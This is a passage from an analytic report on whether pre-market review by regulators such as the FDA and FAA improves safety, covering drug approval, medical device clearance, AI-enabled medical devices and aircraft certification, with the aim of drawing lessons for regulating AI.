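Review also added to what doctors know about the drugs that passed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the FDA built a field of expertise by making companies study and document their products.

### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). More than 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade or so before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and he blamed the law for the shortfall.

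He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and compared that with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He judged usefulness by sales, reasoning that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before 1962, they would have stopped as they gained experience. He found little sign that they had. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on all their prescriptions.

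But the number of new drugs had been falling since the end of the 1950s, before the law existed, and it also fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978 and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were lighter. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation halved the productivity of research, still a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold fall. Peltzman's count also gives the fifth version of an antihistamine the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease.

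The expert panels' findings are the most direct challenge to his measure of usefulness. Doctors kept prescribing many of the drugs for which the panels found no good evidence, so steady sales do not show that a drug works. Patients often get better on their own, and a doctor who sees a few dozen of them cannot easily tell whether the drug helped.

The FDA approved the first beta-blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took several more years to approve it for angina and high blood pressure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI models, attributes to unnamed experts the claim that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who campaigned against what he called the "drug lag", estimated that the delay of a single beta-blocker led to 10,000 deaths a year.

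These figures depend on how many people would have taken the drugs and on what doctors knew at the time. From 1968, American doctors could legally prescribe propranolol for angina, regardless of its labelled uses. Results from the large trials that settled whether beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack did not appear until 1981, so for much of the 1970s a faster regulator would have been relying on an informed guess. A fair estimate also has to subtract the harm that delay prevented. British doctors could prescribe another beta-blocker, practolol, from 1970, but the FDA never approved it. The drug damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of their abdomens, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

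Some Americans almost certainly died because of delays in approving drugs that were available in Europe and would have saved them. But the published totals are too rough to show that stricter review killed more people than it saved.

### Deadlines and safety problems

AIDS activists made the harm caused by delay much harder to ignore. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental treatments. Four years later Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

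Researchers have used the deadlines to study whether rushed reviews lead to more safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the medical researchers Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new boxed warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

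The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency's deputy drug director, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter rechecked the data, admitted he had missed four or five boxed warnings, and said the FDA's records had also left out many. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

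The ratio fell from nearly five to three, which is still large. But the percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs would change the ratio noticeably. Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data count as deadline approvals, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides must have been classifying approvals differently.

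The cause is harder to establish. Reviewers may miss problems when they hurry, but they may also take until the deadline to decide on drugs that worry them. Those drugs would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) provides partial evidence. It followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the FDA's review deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems of the others, but those approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be the danger. The pattern fits reviewers who decide easy cases quickly and either rush or agonise over the hard ones.

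Even if the deadlines let some bad drugs through, they may have saved lives overall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at 56,000 years at most, attributing to faster reviews all the harm done by drugs later withdrawn for safety. The estimate of the gain depends on assumptions about how much the new drugs helped, and the comparison leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with worse side effects than expected.

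### How often does the FDA miss something?

In Downing's data, 71 of the 222 products (32%) had at least one safety event after approval, typically about four years later. The FDA added 61 boxed warnings and issued 59 safety communications, while companies withdrew only three products. A drug with a new warning hasn't necessarily failed. It may still do far more good than harm, and doctors can often use the warning to identify patients who should avoid it.

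The rate was about twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval. The FDA introduced this route in 1992, also under pressure from AIDS patients. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers the 52 new cancer drugs that took this route from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding ordinary warnings to the label, and two left the market for safety reasons.

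These counts show that reviewers regularly approve drugs without knowing all the serious risks, but they don't show how many dangerous drugs would have been on sale without review.

### CAST: a good test result and more deaths

Three years before the FDA introduced accelerated approval, a trial of heart drugs showed how badly a surrogate measure can mislead. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the mid-1980s, the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppress these extra beats very well. The approvals were mainly for patients with serious or troublesome rhythm problems, but many doctors also gave the drugs to heart attack survivors with few symptoms, expecting to prevent sudden deaths.

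The US National Institutes of Health paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats prevent deaths after a heart attack. Researchers first gave the drugs to heart attack survivors and kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Everyone who took the drugs in the main trial had therefore already done well on the surrogate measure, the suppression of extra beats.

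The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The journalist Thomas Moore later estimated that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of Americans, although he had to extrapolate from the trial to patients nobody had followed.

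The extra heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also slowed electrical signals in the heart, which could set off the fatal rhythms that doctors were trying to prevent. Researchers had to count deaths in a trial large enough to compare them, because better measurement of heartbeats would not have revealed this danger.

Surrogate measures are still useful when the real outcome takes years to appear. Early HIV drugs reached patients sooner because the FDA accepted blood tests as evidence, and later trials confirmed that lowering the amount of virus in the blood keeps people alive. Reviewers could trust the measure more once several drugs had both lowered virus levels and improved survival. For the heart drugs, they knew only that patients with more extra beats died more often, not whether reducing those beats would prevent deaths.

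### Vioxx: a harm that took years to find

The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials by then, many for less than six months. After approval, Merck ran a trial to see whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, and the results led to the drug's withdrawal. About 2,600 people took Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 1.5 per 100 patients per year on the drug and 0.78 on placebo.

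Reviewers could not have counted on seeing this risk in 1999. If 2,500 people had taken Vioxx for six months and another 2,500 a placebo, the rates above imply that about 19 of the first group and 10 of the second would have had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Merck also reported that the event rates of the two groups in its trial did not diverge until about 18 months, although critics disputed this. If Merck was right, a six-month trial would have shown no difference.

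Waiting for doctors to report side effects would not have worked well either. Doctors notice when a young patient's liver fails after they start a new pill, but they see heart attacks in older people every week. To detect an increase in something so common, researchers need a comparison group. They can run a trial, as Merck did, or use medical records. David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist whose estimates of the heart damage appear in the previous section, used the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan.

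The monitoring was also slower than it needed to be. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people found several times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The published paper left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients, and its readers learned of them only in 2005, through evidence from lawsuits. The FDA did not get a warning about heart risk onto the label until 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004. At the time, the agency had little power to order a company to run a safety trial on a drug already on sale. Congress gave it that power in 2007.

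### The faster reviews of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a scheme to decide on selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual six to ten. A company could receive a "national priority voucher" for a drug that met a large medical need, for making medicines in the United States, or for cutting prices. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the drugs face the same legal standards as any others, and the usual FDA centre makes the decision.

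Staff gave the Associated Press (2026) a different account, saying that a committee of senior officials voted on approvals and that the scientists who reviewed the data had no vote. The head of the drug centre had declined to sign off on approvals because of doubts about whether the scheme was legal. Eli Lilly wanted the FDA to do the 60-day completeness check on its weight-loss pill in one week, and they agreed on two weeks. When reviewers pointed out that data on the pill's chemistry seemed to be missing, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

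The reviewers could still delay decisions. Reuters found from internal documents that they had held up a decision on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield for more than a month after a death they thought the drug had caused. They also questioned the evidence for bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder. The FDA later rejected it, the first experimental drug to go through the scheme, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*.

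By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, cites a Reuters report that the agency has quietly dropped the program and has awarded no new vouchers since Commissioner Makary left in May. The health department says the program is still running.

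It is too early to say whether the fast reviews missed anything. The first approval was in December 2025, and the cancer drugs with accelerated approval typically had their first safety action more than two years after approval. If these 12 drugs are like those Downing studied, about four will eventually have a safety event even if the reviews were as good as usual. But the two groups may differ, since FDA staff chose to put forward some drugs that they could check quickly.

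Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, said the voucher scheme probably penalised every other application, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. When the scheme was getting under way, the drug centre had lost a fifth of its staff in a year, and the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

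A second change could matter more, because it applies to most new drugs. In February 2026 Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the FDA would normally ask for one main trial instead of two. BioPharma Dive noted that many drugs had already reached the market on a single trial under a 1997 law. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials questioned how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that two of Makary and Prasad’s journal articles, not including the one on single trials, were not FDA policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

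Under the conventional statistical standard, a useless drug has a one-in-40 chance of passing one trial and a one-in-1,600 chance of passing two. Makary and Prasad argue that one well-designed trial can give better evidence than two ordinary ones, and a large trial with a stricter standard could make up for the lack of a second. But if companies test each drug on fewer patients, more side effects will be discovered only after the drug is on sale.

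## What happens when medical devices get a lighter review?

The FDA holds all new medicines to much the same standard, so researchers cannot easily compare strict review with lenient review. Medical devices allow that comparison because, since 1976, the agency has used a strict process called approval for some devices and a more lenient one called clearance for many more.

### Approval and clearance

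Congress sorted devices into three classes. Makers of the simplest devices, such as tongue depressors (Class I), generally only have to register with the FDA. Medium-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs (Class II) usually need clearance, and high-risk ones such as pacemakers (Class III) need approval.

A company seeking approval for a device normally has to run a clinical trial, but the trial is often weaker than one for a drug. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that only 27% of the studies behind approved heart devices assigned patients at random.

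In the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, a company seeks clearance by arguing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also use the same technology, or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of safety question and leave it as safe and effective. Companies often rely on bench tests, such as running an artificial joint in a machine for millions of steps.

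Clearance costs companies much less than approval. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a cleared device and $75 million for an approved one. Clearance is also far more common. Dubin and colleagues found that the FDA cleared 28,246 devices from 2008 to 2017 and approved 310.

### A hip with 95 ancestors

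In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The rubbing can release cobalt and chromium particles, which damage the surrounding tissue. These hips were in Class III, the high-risk class, but older types of Class III device could use the clearance route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or wrote rules requiring approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a timetable for doing this. As of December 2012, the agency still had not done either for 19 types.

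In July 2008 the FDA cleared one of these hips, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to three metal hips from before 1976. Those three had gone out of use because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips. The ASR XL's surface, metal joint and ball size each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

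Surgeons elsewhere had been using ASR hips since 2003. In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that ASR XL patients needed repeat surgery at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put that rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the average for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the hip worldwide. By then about 93,000 people had received some kind of ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

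A long enough trial would probably have caught the problem. At the English and Welsh rates, 200 patients with the ASR XL would have had about 26 repeat operations after five years, compared with 6 among 200 patients with an average hip. If the operations were spread evenly, the numbers after two years would be about 10 and 2 or 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Ardaugh and colleagues are more optimistic because the Australian registry showed a difference after nine months, but a national registry follows far more patients than a typical device trial.

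The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hip implants, which had worn more than bench tests before clearance predicted. A larger ball was one of the features associated with more wear. The agency did not require approval for these hips until 2016, and no metal-on-metal total hip is on the American market today.

Small differences between each device and its predicate add up. Suppose each new device is 2% riskier than its predicate, too little for a reviewer to notice. After 20 generations, the latest device is almost 50% riskier than the original. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* calls this kind of gradual change "predicate creep".

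New devices also inherit gaps in the evidence for their predecessors. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants and found no public clinical data for any of them. Companies could also name a recalled device as a predicate if its maker had withdrawn it voluntarily. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reported that about 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall.

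### Do cleared devices have more recalls?

In a recall, a company removes a product from use or corrects it, sometimes with only a new label or a software patch. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious injury or death. Cleared devices accounted for 80 of them (71%) and approved devices for 21 (19%). The paper concluded that the FDA's review process needed reform.

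Cleared devices accounted for 71% of serious recalls, but they made up about 99% of the new devices in Dubin's count. Dubin and colleagues followed each device from its arrival on the market until its first recall or the end of 2019. Companies recalled 27% of the approved devices and 11% of the cleared ones. Adjusted for time on the market, the recall rate was 2.7 times as high for approved devices as for cleared ones, and 7.3 times as high for the most serious recalls.

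This doesn't mean that approval makes devices more dangerous. Devices that need approval, such as pacemakers, can kill people in ways that wheelchairs cannot, and the FDA more often orders follow-up studies of approved devices, which turn up more problems. The counting also exaggerates the gap, because a company can modify an approved device dozens of times under the original approval. Dubin and colleagues count all the versions as one device but count a recall of any version against it.

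Recall counts by route therefore show which route recalled devices took, but not what would have happened had they taken the other. One clue in Zuckerman's data is that 13 of the 80 cleared devices were in Class III, so they had skipped the stricter review meant for their class, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. Even for these devices, the stricter review might not have helped, because device trials are often too small to reveal a rare malfunction.

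### Europe first or America first?

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certify devices. In the years covered by the studies below, they checked that a high-risk device was safe but, unlike the FDA, did not require proof that it was effective. Companies therefore often launched in Europe first.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27% of the devices that reached Europe first had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that reached the United States first. After adjustment for device type, company size and other factors, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

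The two groups contained different devices, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same devices under both sets of rules. Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 103 never gained American permission. The Europe-first group probably also contained more untried technology, because that is where the American wait was longest. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives a median gap between the two approvals of 1 month for devices that needed only clearance in the United States and 36 months for those that needed a new approval. The comparison may also understate the difference, because Europe had no public database of recalls and the researchers may have missed alerts about devices sold only there. American review probably kept out or delayed some troublesome devices, but the threefold difference does not measure the size of that effect.

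In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) asked how much testing is worth requiring. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open, using data on monthly hospital purchases from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached the US ten months later, but American doctors had more evidence about the stents they could use. Of the stents with FDA approval, 85% had a published trial, with 1,313 patients on average, compared with 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, whose trials averaged 280 patients.

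The economists then found that while the American trials were running, European hospitals' use of the stents being tested increased and became steadier. Their use of other stents neither increased nor became steadier, although both groups of stents had been equally unpredictable at launch. This suggests that European doctors learned from the American trials and almost nothing from their own use of the stents.

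Grennan and Town used these patterns to build a model that weighs better-informed choices against the cost and delay of testing. Total benefit was highest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Europe could have increased total benefit by 3–7% by requiring more testing. Europeans also benefited from the FDA's requirements. If those had fallen to the European level, Europeans would have lost 6.4% of the benefit they got from stents.

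Grennan and Town infer a product's value from what doctors choose, as Peltzman did for drugs. The method is more convincing here because the doctors were responding to published trials instead of their own impressions, and because Grennan and Town checked their estimates against the trial results. But they measured only the value of evidence on effectiveness, since both regions applied a similar safety standard. They also found that monitoring after launch could improve on both systems. If it taught doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, the total benefit would rise by 15–18%.

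### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The best evidence for lighter review comes from Rogers, who studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a lower class. Rogers compared each type before and after the move with similar types whose class did not change.

The FDA, on its own initiative, moved 12 types of device, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, so new models needed clearance instead of approval. Patent filings and submissions of new devices more than doubled, and many of the companies behind them were new to the field. Rogers found no consistent change in deaths and serious injuries, although the preferred estimate pointed to more hospitalisations. The study covered only 12 types, so it could easily have missed a real increase.

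Other device types, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I, where most devices need no review before sale. Reports of hospitalisations fell by 61–71% relative to the comparison devices. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but there had been only 0.2 a year per device type before the move.

Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to legal liability. In the 1990s, a company could often defend itself against an injured patient's lawsuit by pointing to its FDA clearance. Without the review it lost that defence, so it had more reason to make its products safe. This would explain why safety improved more at large companies, which cannot escape a big damages award by going bankrupt as easily as small ones can. It would also explain why safety did not improve when the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such legal protection to lose.

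*Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler's response to an earlier version, identifies a problem with the injury data. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, around the time of many of the moves to Class I. If the new reports added more injuries for the comparison devices than for the deregulated ones, deregulation would look safer than it was. Rogers replies that changes in reporting would not explain the 2015 result, and that the findings hold when serious injuries are measured as a share of all reports.

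A change in legal exposure alone can't easily explain a fall of more than 60% in hospitalisations. The more cautious conclusion, that ending review did not make these simple products more dangerous, seems well supported. It is little evidence about riskier devices, because the FDA chose types that had caused few injuries.

Rogers also found that safety depended on how long a type had existed. Types moved from Class III to Class II less than about 30 years after their introduction tended to become less safe, while types moved later tended to become safer. That makes sense if engineers had had time to discover how the older types fail. But metal-on-metal hips had existed for far longer than 30 years when the FDA cleared the ASR XL, so a type's age is a poor guide to safety if companies keep changing the design. Liability didn't prevent the ASR's failure, even though DePuy's owner, Johnson &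 Johnson, could afford large payouts and later agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle ASR lawsuits.

### What has clearance meant for medical AI?

AI-enabled medical devices are the only AI products with a long record of review before sale. Most are programs that analyse medical images, for instance by flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan so that a radiologist looks at it sooner. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 on the FDA's list in September 2026, none of which uses generative AI. The FDA authorised a record 331 in 2025, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA compiles the list by searching its documents for AI terms, so the list probably omits some devices.

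Nearly all of these devices went through clearance, often with older software as the predicate. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices on the list in August 2024. Just over half had a reported clinical study.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
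| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information on a study | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

In a clinical study, the company may only have run its program on stored scans. Accuracy on scans is a surrogate measure, since a program can find more tumours without helping anyone live longer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports how few devices have been tested for their effect on patients.

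*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for cleared devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

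The 43% is less alarming than it sounds because it is a share of 182 recall events, not of all AI devices. The recalled devices averaged three events each, and companies recalled about 3.4% of all AI devices within a year.

These studies also do not establish that clinical testing prevents recalls, though it may well do so. In the table, devices with hardware were recalled at almost six times the rate of software alone, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. If companies test stand-alone software more often than scanners with built-in AI, some of the apparent benefit of testing comes from the difference between software and hardware. Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware. They estimate that an otherwise typical device with no safety reports has a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the uncertainty around both figures is much larger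 than the gap between them.

A low recall rate can also mean that nobody has noticed the errors. Staff soon notice when a scanner stops working, but when a program misses a small tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and the doctors may never connect the late diagnosis with the software. Surgeons found the flaw in the ASR XL because national registries recorded which artificial hip each patient had received and whether it failed. Few hospitals keep comparable records of which program analysed which scan.

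### Software that changes after clearance

An artificial hip doesn't change after surgery, but a developer can retrain a program every month, and general AI models may change even more often. Normally, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change meets that test and records its reasons, which FDA inspectors can later read.

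Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device. In it, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. For example, the maker of a stroke-detection program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a separate set of scans. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well, needs a new submission.

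Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the test and the company evaluates its own results. That can work if the test is hard to pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes. A good plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans.

The law does guard against one kind of predicate creep. Another company using the stroke program as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version the maker has since updated under the plan.

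## How much of aviation's safety comes from certifying aircraft?

Flying is extremely safe, but the safety record alone does not show how much certification contributes. Regulators examine new designs thoroughly, and aviation authorities also investigate accidents, order repairs to aircraft already in service and set standards for pilots. Airliners are the usual example of a dangerous technology that became safe under strict review, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed an AI regulator modelled partly on the one for aircraft.

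### How regulators certify a design

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, it needs a type certificate for the design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each aircraft it builds also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which design rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets each one. Some rules require physical tests. The wings must bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. These tests sometimes catch flaws. When Airbus bent the wing of a test A380 in 2006, it broke just short of the required load, and Airbus strengthened the wing before airlines received the aircraft.

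Companies rely more on calculation for failures of equipment and software. Engineers classify each possible failure by how bad the result would be, and failures with worse results must be rarer.

| Class of failure | Typical result | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
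| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse and assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they limited each to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

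Nobody can run a test for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If a system fails only when two sensors fail in the same hour, and each sensor fails independently once in 100,000 hours, the system fails about once in 10 billion hours. A system that depends on one such sensor would fail 10,000 times as often as the standard for catastrophic failures allows. It would also break a separate principle, that no single failure should cause a catastrophe.

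However, both requirements apply only if the manufacturer classes the failure as catastrophic. If it concludes that the pilots would cope, it puts the failure in a less severe class, and one sensor may be enough.

The FAA does not have the staff to check all this work, so it delegates much of it under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The manufacturer pays the employees who do these checks, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when doing them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it had roughly 1,500 people in the programme, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

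### Why did flying become safer?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. By 2019, airliners had one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team's chair credited certification with a major role in this record but did not estimate its share.

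A comparison between countries suggests that certification is far from the whole explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and the risk per boarding in the worst group was more than thirty times that in the best. Sorting countries by their records exaggerates the gap, and both 737 MAX crashes fall in the worst group. But airlines everywhere fly mostly Boeing and Airbus jets with the same type certificates, so most of the gap must come from other factors, such as maintenance, training, airports, aircraft age and how closely national authorities supervise airlines.

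Accident investigators find design flaws that certification missed, but their findings prevent further deaths only if somebody makes the repairs. In June 1972 a cargo door burst open on a DC-10 over Ontario, but the pilots landed the plane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, recommended changes to the door. The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a type. Instead, its head accepted the manufacturer's promise to ask airlines to make the changes. In March 1974 the cargo door burst open on a Turkish DC-10 that had not received all the changes, and 346 people died. The FAA then made the repair compulsory. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so that investigators could criticise the regulator more freely.

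In December 1974, the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. No fault in the aircraft contributed to the crash. The engineer Don Bateman had already developed a ground-proximity warning system, which uses downward-pointing radar to sound an alarm when the ground is getting closer too quickly. After the crash, the FAA gave airlines about a year to install it in their large jets.

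Crashes of this kind had been among the deadliest in jet travel, and they soon became rare at American airlines. The warning system was not the only reason, because the FAA also gave air traffic controllers an altitude alarm and clarified the instruction that the TWA crew had misread. Later events strengthen the case that the equipment helped. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The alarm had sounded only about 12 seconds earlier, because its radar pointed down and could not detect a steep slope ahead. Bateman's team was already developing an improved version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, and the FAA required it from 2005. Jets with the new system have hardly ever hit a mountain since, and in several of the exceptions the crew ignored the alarm or switched it off.

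Thousands of jets became safer years after the FAA had certified them, because accidents led to new equipment being installed. Certification helped too, since somebody had to check that the equipment worked.

The TWA crash also led to confidential reporting. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of near misses from pilots and controllers and removed their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional mistakes. How many accidents this has prevented is hard to estimate, because reports can rise either because flying has become more dangerous or because people have become more willing to report.

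Pilots are also better trained than they used to be. They practise engine fires and stalls in simulators, and airlines teach junior pilots to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced, and in Airbus's accident statistics each generation of jets has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. Better technology is the hardest explanation to separate from certification. The FAA requires reliable engines, but airlines would have paid for them anyway, since a broken engine keeps an aircraft on the ground. Richer airlines with better-trained crews also tend to get the newest jets first, so the lower accident rates of newer jets may partly reflect who flies them.

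Certification probably does a lot to keep design flaws from being a common cause of crashes, and modern air travel has never operated without it. But much of the improvement since the 1970s came from finding out what went wrong in service and forcing every airline to fix it.

### How the 737 MAX passed its review

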